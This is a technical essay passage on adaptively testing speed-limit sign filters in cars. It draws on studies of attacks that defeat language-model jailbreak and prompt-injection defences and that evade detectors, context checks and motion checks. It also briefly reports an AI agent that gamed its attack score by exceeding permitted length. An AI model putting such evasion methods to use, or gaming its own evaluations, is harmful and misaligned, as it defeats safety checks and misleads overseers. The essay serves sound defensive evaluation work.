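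Defences for language models have had the same problem. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked 12 defences against jailbreaks, in which a user gets a model to produce forbidden output, and prompt injections, in which someone hides instructions in material the model reads. In most of the original tests, attack success rates were near zero. With adaptive attacks, the rate was above 90% for most of the defences. For one defence against prompt injection, it rose from 2% to 96%.

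Google DeepMind could have misjudged its own model in this way. In *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025) report that a set of hidden instructions worked 92% of the time on Gemini 2.0 but only 18% of the time on Gemini 2.5, which Google had trained to resist such attacks. The researchers then developed new instructions against Gemini 2.5 itself, and the best method succeeded 94.6% of the time in one scenario and 53.6% in another. The two tests used different tasks, so the rates are not strictly comparable, but the 18% clearly did not indicate how often a determined attacker could succeed.

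### What carries over to a sign filter

A plausibility filter is a short list of numerical rules, so it can't hinder an attacker by hiding gradients. An attacker who has the rules and the map can work out which readings the filter accepts, just as the engineer does. Keeping the rules secret would help a little. Nasr and colleagues tested a defence called MELON, which relies on a check that the attacker isn't supposed to know about. Their attack succeeded 76% of the time without that knowledge and 95% of the time with it. A plausibility filter has less to keep secret than MELON, often just a few tolerances.

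The simplicity of the rules is also a strength. Nasr and colleagues tested four detectors that are neural networks themselves, and their search-based attack succeeded more than 90% of the time against three and 71% of the time against the fourth. An attacker can fool such a detector and the model behind it with the same input. No input can make the rules' subtraction come out wrong, so an attacker who adapts to the rules can make better use of the accepted set but can't enlarge it without also changing the map or the last limit.

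Results for language models fit this distinction between learned filters and fixed rules. Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AutoDojo*, built a program that adapts prompt injections to the defence in place. They tested it against ten defences for AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks with tools such as email. On one model, the attack success rate against PIGuard, a learned filter, rose from 0% with static attacks to 28% with adaptive ones. Three defences that restrict what the agent may do, whatever it reads, did much better, with attacks succeeding at most 11% of the time on every type of task. One of the three made the agent much less useful, but the other two reduced its usefulness only a little.

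PIGuard did worst when the user had left the agent a lot of freedom. The adaptive attack succeeded 17% of the time when the request specified the whole task, and 54% when the agent was asked to follow whatever instructions a document contained. In the second case, an attacker can write the malicious instruction as ordinary content, which gives the filter nothing unusual to detect. An attacker has the same advantage with a false 45 on a 35 mph street, since it looks like a real change of limit, and a wider tolerance in the car's plausibility check lets more such readings through.

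The 90% success rates for language models therefore don't predict how often an attack on a sign will work. That still depends on the classifier. But a static test of a sign filter is misleading for the same reason as the other static tests, and the remedy is similar.

### A test procedure

The engineer first freezes the filter's rules, tolerances and map version, and what the car does after it rejects a reading. If the engineer adjusts a tolerance whenever an altered sign gets through and then reuses the same signs, the test becomes static, because those signs were designed against the old filter. Any change to the filter therefore requires new attacks.

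The next step is to write down what the attacker knows and can change. Computer security researchers normally assume that the attacker knows the design, so the attacker here should know the rules and the map. Access to the classifier can vary, and Nasr and colleagues distinguish full access, access to the model's scores, and access to its final answers only. A test with full access shows what is possible, while a transfer attack is closer to what a car will encounter on the road. The description should also cover how much of the sign the attacker may alter, how many attempts they get, and whether they can alter the previous sign, because that sign sets the last speed limit.

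The engineer then lists the accepted set for each location, using the method from the 35 mph street. The locations should include streets where the map is out of date. The list should include "no reading", to cover hidden signs.

From each list, the tester chooses the most harmful error that an attacker can cause. If P(v) is the chance that an attack makes the car read v, and H(v) is the harm when it does, the best target is the value in E, the set of accepted wrong readings, with the highest

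P(v) × H(v)

In the braking example, the newer risk curve made the pedestrian seven times as likely to die after a reading of 45 as after a reading of 40. The attacker should therefore prefer 45 unless 40 is more than seven times as easy to cause. Because P(v) is unknown, the tester has to try several targets on stored images before making physical signs.

#### Aiming for an error that passes

The attack has to cause a misreading and get it accepted, so the tester needs one measure that covers both. The total probability that the classifier gives to the readings in E can mislead, because it can be higher for an attack that fails than for one that succeeds. Suppose one altered sign gets 15% for each of 25, 30, 40 and 45, and 40% for 35. The total for E is 60%, but the classifier still reads 35, so the attack fails. Another sign gets 50% for 45, 30% for 35 and 20% for readings outside the accepted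 set. Its total for E is 50%, but the classifier reads 45 and the attack succeeds.

Tramèr and colleagues recommend a consistent measure, one for which a higher value always means a stronger attack. For a filter with fixed rules, a suitable one is

margin = (highest score of any reading in E) − (highest score of any other reading)

The margin is positive exactly when the classifier misreads the sign and the filter accepts the misreading. It is −25 percentage points for the first sign and +20 for the second. For a car's real approach to a sign, the tester would average the margin over many views, as in the attacks described earlier. If the filter contains learned parts, such as a digit reader, the attack has to fool those too.

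A weak attack can make any filter look good, so the tester also has to check the attack. According to Athalye and colleagues, an optimised attack is suspect if random changes find errors that it misses, if allowing larger alterations doesn't raise its success rate, or if it ever fails when there is no limit on the alteration. On a road, an attacker with no limits could cover the 35 sign with a printed 45. If the car doesn't accept even that, either the test set-up is faulty or the car would also reject a real new 45 sign.

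A well-known 2019 checklist, summarised in *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026), also calls for testers to try several different kinds of attack and check that each has stopped improving. People should attack the filter as well as automated searches. On a selected set of language-model defences, Nasr and colleagues' automated search succeeded in 69% of cases, while the participants in a public competition together succeeded in all of them.

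#### Counting what the car does

A misreading that passes the filter is harmless if the car corrects it before using it, so the tester should run the whole system and count only errors that change what the car does. Such an error would be a wrong set speed in a car that adopts limits automatically, and could be a warning that fails to sound at 43 mph in a car that only warns the driver. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) applies a similar rule to AI agents that use websites. If a defence raises alarms, an attack counts as successful only if the agent carries out the harmful action before the first alarm.

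The final drives should use different views and lighting from those used to make the signs. Otherwise the result may show only that the attack works on the images used to develop it.

The test report should give the worst result for each location, whether from an adaptive or a static attack, with the static result beside it. Adaptive attacks are not always stronger. Shi and colleagues tested eight defences with three attack methods, and the adaptive version did at least as well as the static one in 16 of the 24 combinations. The static version did better in the other eight, perhaps because the defence gave the adaptive search poor guidance without making the model safer.

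The report should also give the rate of false alarms on clean roads, measured with the same tolerances, because a filter that rejects everything would stop every false reading but be useless. Ma and colleagues found that PIGuard and another learned filter reduced the share of ordinary tasks that agents completed by a quarter to a half, a loss that the attack success rate doesn't measure.

### A worked example

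This example uses invented results for the same 35 mph street, with a correct map and a tolerance of 10 mph. The engineer has 100 altered signs from earlier attacks, each of which makes the camera read a wrong limit. The camera reads 95 of them as 85 mph and five as 45 mph, so the filter rejects the 95 and accepts the five.

The engineer then makes 100 new signs designed to be read as 45. Causing a specific misreading is harder than causing just any misreading, so the camera still reads 35 on 30 of them. It reads 45 on 58 signs, 40 on four and 85 on eight. The filter rejects only the eight readings of 85. The engineer then drives past every sign, old and new, in a car that adopts limits automatically. With one of the old signs and seven of the new ones, the camera reads 45 at first but correctly reads 35 before the car changes its set speed.

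| | Old signs | New signs |
|---|---|---|
| Signs tested | 100 | 100 |
| Camera reads a wrong limit | 100 | 70 |
| Filter rejects the reading | 95 | 8 |
| Filter accepts the reading | 5 | 62 |
| Car adopts the wrong limit | 4 | 55 |
| Share of misreadings blocked | 95 / 100 = 95% | 8 / 70 = 11% |
| Attack success rate | 4 / 100 = 4% | 55 / 100 = 55% |

The block rate is a percentage of the signs that the camera misread, while the success rate is a percentage of all signs. The new signs cause misreadings less often, but their success rate is almost 14 times as high. With 100 signs, chance alone could move the 55% by about ten points either way.

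A block rate of 11% makes the filter look almost worthless, which is also wrong. Suppose that without a filter, an attacker who aims for 85 gets the car to adopt it with 90 signs out of 100. The average overspeed over all 100 signs is then

(90 × 50) / 100 = 45 mph

With the filter, 51 of the new signs make the car adopt 45 and four make it adopt 40, so the average is

(51 × 10 + 4 × 5) / 100 = 5.3 mph

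The filter removed 88% of the overspeed, although it blocked few of the attacks designed to pass it. A test using the old signs would have put the average overspeed at 0.4 mph and the reduction at 99%. Average overspeed is a crude measure of harm, because danger grows faster than speed.

Attacks may cause the most speeding at a location where they succeed less often. On the street where the map still says 45, the filter with all its rules accepts readings of up to 50. Suppose signs that aim for 50 make the car adopt that limit in 46 cases out of 100 and never cause it to adopt another wrong limit. The average overspeed is then 6.9 mph, more than on the first street, even though fewer attacks succeed. If one street in 20 has an outdated map, the average over all the streets is about 5.4 mph, which hides the higher overspeed on those streets. An attacker can choose the street, so the engineer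 should report each type of location separately.

To measure false alarms, the engineer drives past 1,000 unaltered signs that the camera reads correctly. The filter rejects 12 of the readings, a false alarm rate of 1.2%. If most of the 12 are at roadworks, the engineer should report that, because a car that ignores temporary limits puts road workers at risk.

### The falling cost of adapting

Adapting an attack used to require an expert who had studied the defence. Tramèr and colleagues wrote in 2020 that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated". *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) measured how well AI agents could do this work on defences for image classifiers. The strongest group of agents broke 87% of the defences that educators had rewritten as exercises, but only 37% of those in researchers' original code.

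In the first version of that paper, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) recorded where the agents got stuck. They counted a defence as broken if the attack reduced the classifier's accuracy to less than half its normal level. The best agent on real code broke 11 of 51 defences. In 20 of its 40 failures, it could not get the defence into a form that took an image and returned an answer. In another nine, it could not obtain a gradient. A filter that consists of a few comparisons presents neither obstacle, although the sign classifier in front of it may. The attempts cost only $0.51 to $3.74 per defence.

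Those scores are now old. The benchmark's public results page, *Traces for Automatic Exploitation of Adversarial Example Defenses*, lists no Claude model later than 3.7 Sonnet. Later studies have mostly tested attacks on language models, so they don't give a current figure for image defences, but they show agents doing more of the expert's job.

In *Claudini* (2026), agents wrote new attack algorithms instead of attacking one defence at a time. They started with more than 30 published methods, tried changes and built on what worked. Against a model that screens requests for harmful content, the best new algorithm succeeded on 80% of test queries, compared with 48% for the best published one. Against a model trained to resist prompt injection, the rates were 100% and 82%, even though the agents had developed the algorithm on unrelated models and a different task.

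The agents mostly recombined existing ideas, and they did far worse without the library of earlier methods. Research on sign attacks could serve as a similar library. However, the *Claudini* attacks need full access to the target model, which someone attacking a car will rarely have. One agent also began to game its score, for instance by exceeding the permitted length of the attack text, and the gains disappeared on new test cases. An engineer who uses agents to attack a filter should therefore not give them access to the final test drives.

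*AutoDojo* needs much less access. Its program gets only a success or failure result for each attempt, and it stops after six rounds. Shi and colleagues spent less than $10 on a highly successful attack against an undefended version of Gemini.

Not every adaptive attack works so well. *AgentDyn* (2026) reports that hand-made adaptive attacks raised the success rate from 0.9% to only 3.0% against Claude Sonnet 4.5, and from 5.0% to 5.6% against GPT-5.1. The paper attributes this to attack methods lagging behind the defences. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), a more extensive study of later Claude models, used automated attacks with 7,826 harmful requests. Static disguises for the requests almost always failed, and most of the successes came from attacks that adapted over repeated attempts. Testing with only the static attacks would have missed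 most of the remaining weakness.

Physical tests of signs will not get easier as quickly, because someone still has to print the signs and drive past them. Testing the signs on a screen first, as Morgulis and colleagues did, reduces that work. After every software or map update, an engineer could likewise list the errors the filter accepts, attack the classifier on stored images, and take to the track only the signs that produce one of those errors. Google DeepMind already runs its adaptive attacks continuously against past, current and future versions of Gemini. For a car, map updates matter as much as software updates, because they can change which errors the filter accepts on a street even if nobody has changed the filter.

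## What such tests have found in similar checks

Apparently, no one has published a test of a production car's map cross-check. The closest evidence on adaptive attacks comes from other perception systems that compare a detection with its surroundings, its movement or data from other vehicles. These checks failed almost completely in some tests and caught nearly every attack in others, depending largely on whether the attacker could also change the information the check used for comparison.

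### Fooling a detector and its context check together

In *ADC*, Yin, Li and colleagues (2021) attacked SCEME, a check that learns what surroundings are normal for each type of object. In their opening example, a camera films a stop sign at an intersection, and an attacker alters the image so that the detector reports a speed limit sign. The check can catch this because speed limit signs do not normally stand at intersections. The attacker therefore also has to alter the rest of the scene, for instance so that the detector reports other cars instead of the intersection.

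For each object, SCEME produces a list of numbers, called a context profile, that describes how the object relates to other objects, the background and the whole scene. It has one autoencoder for each type of object, which is a network that compresses its input and then tries to rebuild it. An autoencoder rebuilds familiar inputs much better than unfamiliar ones. If the detector reports a speed limit sign, SCEME passes the profile to the autoencoder for speed limit signs and raises an alarm if the rebuilt profile differs too much from the original. Against attacks that weren't designed to evade it, SCEME ranked an altered example as more suspicious than a normal one over 95% of the time.

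An attacker who knows about SCEME has two goals and can combine them by minimising

(loss for the chosen labels) + α × (total rebuilding error)

while keeping the change to each pixel below a fixed limit. The first term falls as the detector becomes more confident in the false label, and the second falls as the context profiles look more normal. The number α sets the balance between them. Standard methods can't minimise this sum directly. The choice of autoencoder depends on the label, which changes during the attack, and the autoencoders may be separate from the detector, so that no gradient runs from them back to the image. Yin and colleagues approximate the solution in three steps:

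1. Alter the image until the detector gives the false label.
2. Leave the image alone and calculate how the context profiles would have to change to look normal.
3. Alter the image again so that the detector produces both the false label and the adjusted profiles.

The stop sign is only an illustration. The experiments used two public collections of everyday photographs, PASCAL VOC and MS COCO, and false labels chosen at random. The attacks were digital and could change each pixel by up to 10 on a scale of 0 to 255. In the main test, the attacker had full access to the detector and the check. The table shows the share of attempts that both fooled the detector and passed the check, calculated by multiplying two rates from the paper.

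| Aim of the attack | VOC, ignoring the check | VOC, designed to pass it | COCO, ignoring the check | COCO, designed to pass it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Give an object a false label | 19% | 80% | 11% | 73% |
| Hide an object | 30% | 86% | 11% | 69% |
| Add a false object | 39% | 66% | 15% | 57% |

Attacks designed to pass the check as well fooled the detector only slightly less often. For false labels on VOC, the share of attempts that fooled the detector fell from 97% to 89%, while the share of those successful attempts that also passed the check rose from 20% to 91%. Yin and colleagues report over 85% fooling and over 80% evasion in most cases. Adding objects was harder and fooled the detector only 66% to 68% of the time.

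These figures come from a setting of the check so strict that it also flagged 10% of unaltered images. A setting with few enough false alarms for use in a car would miss more attacks.

Keeping the trained networks and their training data secret didn't help either. In another test, the attacker had neither but knew the system's design, so they trained a copy on similar photographs. Attacks built on the copy gave an object a false label and passed the check in 81% of attempts, about the same as with full access. This attacker still had an easier task than someone attacking a car, because the car's detector may have a quite different design from the attacker's copy.

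Someone with a sticker can alter the sign but not the rest of the scene. In the closest test to this, the attacker could change only the target object. The attack fooled the detector in 67% of attempts, down from 89% when the whole image could be changed, and 89% of those successes also passed the check. Overall, 59% of attempts both fooled the detector and passed the check, three times the rate for an attacker who could change the whole image but made no attempt to pass the check. However, the test used edits to a stored picture, not a real object.

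On COCO, attacks tended to succeed less often in pictures with more objects. Yin and colleagues suspect this is because it is harder to make many objects fit a false label than a few. If so, a check like this would be easiest to fool when a sign stands alone beside an empty road.

### Attacking without seeing the result

Cai, Rane and colleagues (2022), in *Zero-Query Transfer Attacks on Context-Aware Object Detectors*, gave their attacker one attempt and no way to see whether it had worked. Their check is a fixed rule, which makes it closer to a plausibility filter than SCEME is. It accepts a set of detected objects only if every pair has appeared together in the training photographs. For example, it would accept a person, a boat and water but reject a boat and a stop sign.

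The attacker first chooses the false label for the target, then looks up which labels occur together with it. For each other object in the picture, the attacker picks whichever of these labels is easiest to cause, using a table of success rates measured in advance. For example, to get a crosswalk labeled as a boat, the attacker might also get a nearby stop sign labeled as water. A similar table for speed limits would give a tester the P(v) needed to choose the best target on the 35 mph street.

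The test used 500 photographs with two to six objects each. With changes of up to 50 steps per pixel, the planned attack gave the target its false label and passed the check in 92% to 93% of cases on the detector it was made for, and in 34% to 62% on other detectors. Attacks with randomly chosen labels succeeded in 31% to 34% of cases on the detector they were made for, and in 18% to 30% on others. With a limit of 10 steps, the planned attack succeeded in only 15% to 28% of cases on other detectors.

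The attacker and the defender used the same record of which objects occur together, but Cai and colleagues admit that this rarely happens in practice. Lacking the defender's record is less of a problem for an attacker who faces a map cross-check, because the number on the sign is usually the one the check expects.

Feedback made the attack stronger in *Context-Aware Transfer Attacks for Object Detection* (Cai, Xie and colleagues, 2022). An attacker who could see the results of up to five earlier attempts, and change the plan after each one, succeeded 50% to 75% of the time on unfamiliar detectors. The attack also adds objects that are not there, so to make a detector report a bird as a table, it might add a phantom chair beside the bird. Both studies were digital, but a car gives similar feedback if it displays the speed limit it has accepted. Anyone who can borrow the same model of car could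 drive it past a test sign and look at the dashboard.

### Checks on how an object moves

A car's camera records an object in many frames, so a check can also use the object's movement. *That Person Moves Like A Car* (Man, Muller and colleagues, 2023) presents PercepGuard, which compares an object's label with its movement. The detector draws a box around each object in every frame, and a second network predicts the type of object from the shapes and positions of the boxes alone. If the detector reports a person but the boxes move like a car, PercepGuard raises an alarm. It needs only about five frames to make this comparison.

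The attacker in these tests put a pattern on the back of a vehicle so that the car behind would detect a person and might brake hard. The attacker had full knowledge of the detector and PercepGuard. Man and colleagues first added patterns digitally to recorded driving videos. With the largest patterns, PercepGuard caught every attack designed without regard to it, but only 86% of the adaptive attacks, which were designed to pass it. About 13% of all the adaptive attempts fooled the detector without raising an alarm.

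The attacker could exploit scenes in which a car and a pedestrian seem to move alike. When one car follows another at 30 mph, the car in front hardly moves in the image. A pedestrian seen from a stationary car may not move much either, so the attacker only has to make the bounding box tall and narrow.

Man and colleagues then gave PercepGuard two more inputs, the car's speed and its speed relative to the object. These can reveal implausible detections, such as a person keeping pace with a car at 30 mph. With them, PercepGuard detected 99.4% of adaptive attacks. These tests used simulated driving instead of recorded videos, so the improvement may partly reflect the different data.

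In the simulation, PercepGuard still caught 98% of the attacks when the attacker could also falsify the relative speed, 85% when the attacker could falsify the car's own speed instead, and 73% when the attacker could falsify both. Relative speed adds little to the check because it can be estimated from how fast the bounding box grows, and the attacker already influences the box. The car's own speed comes from a separate sensor, which a pattern on another vehicle cannot affect. A speed limit stored in a map is similarly independent of the camera. Man and colleagues mention it as another possible input but did not test it.

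They also tested PercepGuard on real roads and in a parking garage, showing the patterns on a 40-inch monitor on the back of a pickup truck or projecting them from the car behind. Of the adaptive patterns, 45.5% of those on the monitor and 20% of those projected fooled the detector, and PercepGuard caught all of those that did. The evidence is limited because the road tests produced only 45 videos in total, but the check clearly made the attack more expensive. Man and colleagues estimate that a pattern as large as the most successful ones in the recorded videos would need a 120-inch outdoor display, costing perhaps $40,000.

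PercepGuard missed two attacks on the road. In each, the monitor displayed pictures of people instead of an optimised pattern while both vehicles were moving at 2 mph, a normal speed for a pedestrian. The detections were false but plausible, like a reading of 45 on the 35 mph street.

#### The same check on a drone

PercepGuard did far worse against *FlyTrap* (Xie, Fakih and colleagues, 2025), an attack on drones that follow a person. The person opens an umbrella printed with a pattern that makes the drone's tracker shrink its box to a small part of the umbrella. The drone then flies closer, as if the person had moved away. Xie and colleagues tested the attack against four trackers on recorded videos, with full knowledge of each tracker. PercepGuard raised an alarm 60.7% of the time on average when the attack wasn't designed to evade it. The rate fell to 2.8% when the attack also kept the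 box in the proportions of a standing person.

PercepGuard's detection rate for the adapted attack was lower than the 5% false alarm rate that Man and colleagues had measured on ordinary driving videos. On the drone videos, however, its false alarm rate was only 0.7%, so it still flagged the adapted attack slightly more often than normal tracking. The added constraint did not weaken the attack, whose average score for shrinking the box rose from 54% to 57%.

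The two studies are compatible. Xie and colleagues tested the version of PercepGuard that uses only the boxes, without speeds, and their attacker probably also had an easier task. The pattern on the truck had to make a vehicle pass for a pedestrian, whereas their attacker only had to make a drone misjudge its distance from the real person it was following. A person further away would also produce a smaller upright box. A false number on a speed limit sign has the same advantage.

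Xie and colleagues also used printed umbrellas to draw commercial drones closer, so the attack works outdoors on products whose software they did not know. Those drones were not running PercepGuard, and the 2.8% figure comes only from video.

A second check, VOGUES, scored better. It compares the tracked box with the output of a separate person detector and with the person's pose. The adapted attack reduced its alarm rate from 88.8% to 52.4%. But an ordinary umbrella set off the alarm 66.3% of the time, so making the drone work in the rain would require loosening the check. Designers of sign filters face the same problem at roadworks.

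### False data from another car

Some experimental cars share sensor data so that each can detect objects hidden from its own sensors. In *On Data Fabrication in Collaborative Vehicular Perception*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2023) studied an attacker who controls one of these cars and sends false data to another, to make it detect a vehicle that isn't there or miss one that is.

Random false data would be easy to spot because real lidar data follows physical rules. For example, a laser beam stops at the first solid surface it hits, leaving a shadow behind that surface. The attacker therefore simulates the sensor by placing a digital model of a car at the chosen spot and calculating where each beam would have hit it. This requires no access to the victim's software. In simulated traffic, the attack added a false vehicle in 86% of cases, and a similar method removed a real one in 87%.

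One earlier check, CARLO, looks for beams that seem to have passed through a solid object. It caught 77.7% of the false vehicles, with a 3.9% false alarm rate. When the attacker let fewer beams pass through, CARLO caught 63.8%, with a 14.7% false alarm rate, and the attack succeeded only slightly less often. When no beams passed through, the false vehicles looked solid, so CARLO did little better than guessing. The attack still worked more than 70% of the time.

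Zhang and colleagues then designed a check in which each car shares a map of the areas of road it senses as free or occupied, and the receiving car compares these maps with the objects it has detected. The check caught 81% to 84% of the attacks on a chosen spot, even though the attacker knew about it and sent a false map to match the false data. The paper's summary gives a figure of 91.5%. In replays of data from three real cars on a test site, the check raised the alarm at least 1.5 seconds before a collision or hard braking.

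This check worked better because the attacker could not change what the honest cars saw. It needs at least one honest car with a view of the spot. In the simulation, such cars covered 95.6% of the area within 30 metres of the victim. A second attacker reduced the detection rate by about five percentage points.

Cars can also share simpler messages that list only objects and their positions. An attacker can add a false entry without simulating a sensor, and 98.7% of attempts to add a vehicle this way succeeded. Attempts to remove a vehicle succeeded only 0.3% of the time, because other cars still reported it. Similarly, accepting a stop sign from either the camera or the map makes a real sign harder to hide but a false one easier to add.

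Zhang and colleagues point out that an attacker can get around a majority vote among the cars by sending the false data only to the victim. The other cars don't receive the data, so they can't vote against it.

Comparing reports from several cars would protect less well against an altered sign than against false lidar data. In these tests, the cars that weren't sending false data saw the road correctly, but cars of the same model may all misread an altered sign. If they all report 45, their agreement makes the false limit look more reliable. Readings from a different make of car, or from before someone altered the sign, would be better evidence.

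### When the context comes from a map

The second and third steps of the ADC attack make the context fit the false label. They have no equivalent against a map cross-check, because a sticker can change the speed limit the car reads but not the limit in its map.

Image-based checks are also weak against attacks that hide a sign from the detector, though a map can still list that sign. PercepGuard can't check an object the detector misses, because there is no bounding box to track. Yin and colleagues note that hiding an object generally doesn't make the rest of the scene look inconsistent.

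But an attacker who wants the car to read 45 on the 35 mph street doesn't need to change the context, because 45 already fits it. How often a false 45 would get through therefore depends on how often the attacker can make the car read 45, and ADC's 80% success rate doesn't estimate that.

Other rules in a sign filter depend more on the camera. The last accepted limit may come from another altered sign, and appearance rules use the same image as the classifier. If a car judged the type of road from its camera rather than its map, an attacker might influence that too. The results for ADC are more relevant to these rules than to the map.

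An attacker might also get the car to look up the wrong entry in a correct map. The car finds the entry from its position, which usually comes partly from satellite signals that an attacker can imitate with a radio transmitter. Zhang and colleagues list this among the general threats to connected cars but did not test it. The car could easily reject a false position in the middle of a lake, so a more careful attacker would choose a nearby road that runs in the same direction but has a higher speed limit.

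Suppose the car is on the 35 mph street, but its position estimate places it on a parallel road with a limit of 55. With a tolerance of 10, the map cross-check now accepts readings from 45 to 65 and rejects the true 35. If the car falls back on the map after a rejection, it will use 55 even though no one has touched the sign. This attack takes much more equipment than a sticker, and the false position has to keep matching the car's movements. A car that also tracks its position with wheel sensors and a camera would be harder to attack this way.

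## Setting the tolerance and limiting what an accepted reading can do

After testing a filter, an engineer can change how far a reading may differ from the map before the filter rejects it, and what the car does with a reading that passes. A tighter tolerance leaves the attacker less room but makes the filter reject more true speed limits. Engineers who protect water plants and power grids face the same trade-off and have a way to measure it.

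### The largest error that raises no alarm

Urbina, Giraldo and colleagues (2016), in *Limiting the Impact of Stealthy Attacks on Industrial Control Systems*, studied attackers who falsify sensor readings in an industrial plant. A detector predicts each reading from a model of the plant and raises an alarm if the actual reading differs from the prediction by more than a threshold, τ. An attacker who knows the model and the threshold can stay just inside it, which makes this a zero-alarm attack:

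false reading = predicted reading ± τ

An attacker who keeps every error below the detector's threshold is never caught, so the usual measure of a detector, the share of attacks it catches, is always zero. If engineers lower the threshold, the attacker chooses a smaller error. Urbina and colleagues therefore plot the largest deviation an undetected attacker can cause in the physical system per unit of time against the average time between false alarms. Of two detectors that raise false alarms equally often, the better one allows the smaller deviation.

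A detector without memory judges each reading separately, so the attacker can use the whole threshold every time. A detector with memory keeps a running sum, S, of the differences. It subtracts a small allowance, δ, at each step so that ordinary noise does not build up:

new S = max(0, old S + |difference| − δ)

A detector with memory raises an alarm when S exceeds τ. The attacker can use up τ once, but after that can add only δ per reading. If each prediction builds on the previous reading, n false readings can move the plant by up to nτ when the detector has no memory, and by up to τ + nδ when it does.

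Urbina and colleagues tested this on a water tank in a room-sized treatment plant. The attacker reported a level that rose more slowly than the real one, and had to hide a difference of 30 cm to make the tank overflow. The detector without memory allowed this unless its threshold was so low that it raised many false alarms. The detector with memory could prevent a spill while raising a false alarm about every 170 minutes.

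A more detailed model of the plant also slowed the attacker. In another part of the plant, the attacker needed over five minutes to make the water dangerously acidic when the detector used the most detailed model, but less than three minutes with either of two simpler ones. In a sign filter, the map serves as the model.

Renganathan, Hashemi and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Tuning of Anomaly Detectors in Cyber-Physical Systems with Stealthy Attacks*, calculated what it costs to be cautious about false alarms. Suppose an engineer knows the standard deviation σ of the ordinary differences but not how they are distributed. For a single measurement, a threshold that guarantees a false alarm rate of at most A lets through errors of up to

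σ / √A

The threshold is 4.5 standard deviations for a false alarm rate of 5%, and 10 for a rate of 1%. The differences between map and sign speed limits don't follow a bell curve, because most are zero and the rest come in steps of 5 or 10 mph, so the lower bell-curve thresholds of about 2.0 and 2.6 don't apply. An engineer should instead set the threshold by counting how often differences of each size occur.

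### How often the map and the sign disagree

Nexar's *Maps vs. Ground Truth in Phoenix, AZ* compared speed limits that dashcams recorded in October 2021 with the city's own data and with OpenStreetMap, a map that anyone can edit. Between 3% and 6% of the limits in the map data were wrong, and OpenStreetMap had no limit in 47% of cases. Nexar also estimated that 2.5% of street signs in Las Vegas change each year. The company sells road data from dashcams, so it has an interest in showing that maps go out of date.

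If speed limits change at the Las Vegas rate, a map that starts out perfect will have up to 2.5% of them wrong just before a yearly update, 0.6% before a quarterly one and 0.1% before a fortnightly one. EROAD's *Moving to fortnightly speed data updates* (2026) announced a switch from quarterly to fortnightly updates, because old limits could make the company's reports show drivers speeding when they weren't. Carmakers may update their maps less often. According to McLoughlin, writing for the map company HERE, European rules entitle drivers to free map updates for at least seven years but let the manufacturer decide how often. At the Las Vegas rate, a car that never received an update would have about 16% of its limits wrong after seven years.

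A change in the law can also make thousands of map entries wrong at once. When Wales cut the limit from 30 to 20 mph on roads with closely spaced street lamps, the makers of the navigation app CoPilot supplied the new data to that app first and to their other products later. A car with a tolerance of 5 mph would have rejected the true limit on all these roads until its map included the change.

Temporary limits add to the disagreements. Wazeopedia's *Speed limit*, a guide for the volunteers who edit Waze's map, suggests that it may be wise to enter roadworks limits only for long projects. On other roads, the camera may have no number to compare. Zimmermann (2022), also writing for HERE, said that up to 60% of European limits have no explicit sign. Many of these are implied by another sign, such as one that marks the start of a town.

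A filter also needs a rule for roads where the map lists no speed limit. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's draft *Intelligent Speed Assistance Test and Rating Protocol* (2026) has cars drive past speed limit signs on a closed track. A map is unlikely to contain those limits, so a car that ignores any sign its map doesn't confirm could fail. Carmakers therefore have a reason to accept the camera's reading wherever the map lists no limit, which gives attackers a reason to look for such roads.

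### Four tolerances on the 35 mph street

Before choosing a tolerance, an engineer should add the legal-values check, which rejects no true limits if its list is complete. Some current cars seem to lack this check. Awan (2026) reported in *Real-world testing reveals weaknesses in intelligent speed assist approval framework* that all three cars in the Thatcham test displayed limits that are not legal in Britain, including 5, 10, 15 and 100 mph. A Thatcham engineer recommended filtering out such readings, which can cause harsh braking or acceleration if the car's cruise control uses them.

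The table applies four tolerances to the 35 mph street, assuming that the map is correct and that the car checks only whether a reading is a legal value and is within the tolerance of the map's limit. For the last column, suppose that a car passes 20 speed limit signs a day and that the map differs from the sign at 4% of them. Half of the differences are 5 mph, 30% are 10, 15% are 15 and 5% are 25. The 4% is in the middle of Nexar's range, but the daily sign count and the breakdown of differences are invented.

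| Tolerance | Accepted readings | Largest overspeed | True changes rejected | Days between false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 35 | 0 | all | 1.3 |
| 5 mph | 30 to 40 | 5 mph | 10 mph or more | 2.5 |
| 10 mph | 25 to 45 | 10 mph | 15 mph or more | 6.3 |
| 20 mph | 15 to 55 | 20 mph | 25 mph or more | 25 |

The largest overspeed and the days between false alarms correspond to the two sides of Urbina and colleagues' measure, which lets the designer choose how to express the harm. Overspeed understates the harm here. Under the exponential model of Elvik and colleagues, deaths would rise to 1.9 times their normal number if all traffic went 5 mph faster, 3.6 times at 10 mph and 13 times at 20 mph. Raising the largest overspeed from 10 to 20 mph is therefore a poor trade-off, even though it makes false alarms four times rarer.

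A more accurate map would let the designer set a tighter tolerance without causing more false alarms. If the map disagreed with only 0.4% of signs, a tolerance of 5 mph would cause a false alarm every 25 days, the same rate as a tolerance of 20 mph with the old map. The largest overspeed an attacker could cause would fall from 20 mph to 5 mph. More frequent map updates can't achieve all of this, because short roadworks may begin and end between two updates.

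False alarms can be dangerous. Suppose the map shows 45 mph and roadworks have lowered the limit to 25. A filter with a tolerance of 10 mph rejects the true reading, and a car that falls back on the map drives past the workers 20 mph too fast, even though nobody has attacked it. Urbina and colleagues point out that an automatic response to an alarm must be safe even when the alarm is false, and falling back on the map after rejecting a low reading is not.

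One remedy is to use a different tolerance in each direction:

A = { v in L : m − t₁ ≤ v ≤ m + t₂ }

Here t₁ is the tolerance for readings below the map's limit and t₂ the tolerance for readings above it. Suppose that, where the true limit differs from the map's, it is lower three quarters of the time, whatever the size of the difference. With t₁ = 20 and t₂ = 5, the filter raises a false alarm about every 7.7 days, slightly less often than with a tolerance of 10 in both directions, and the largest overspeed is halved. Most of the remaining false alarms occur where the authorities have raised a limit, so the car drives too slowly instead of too fast.

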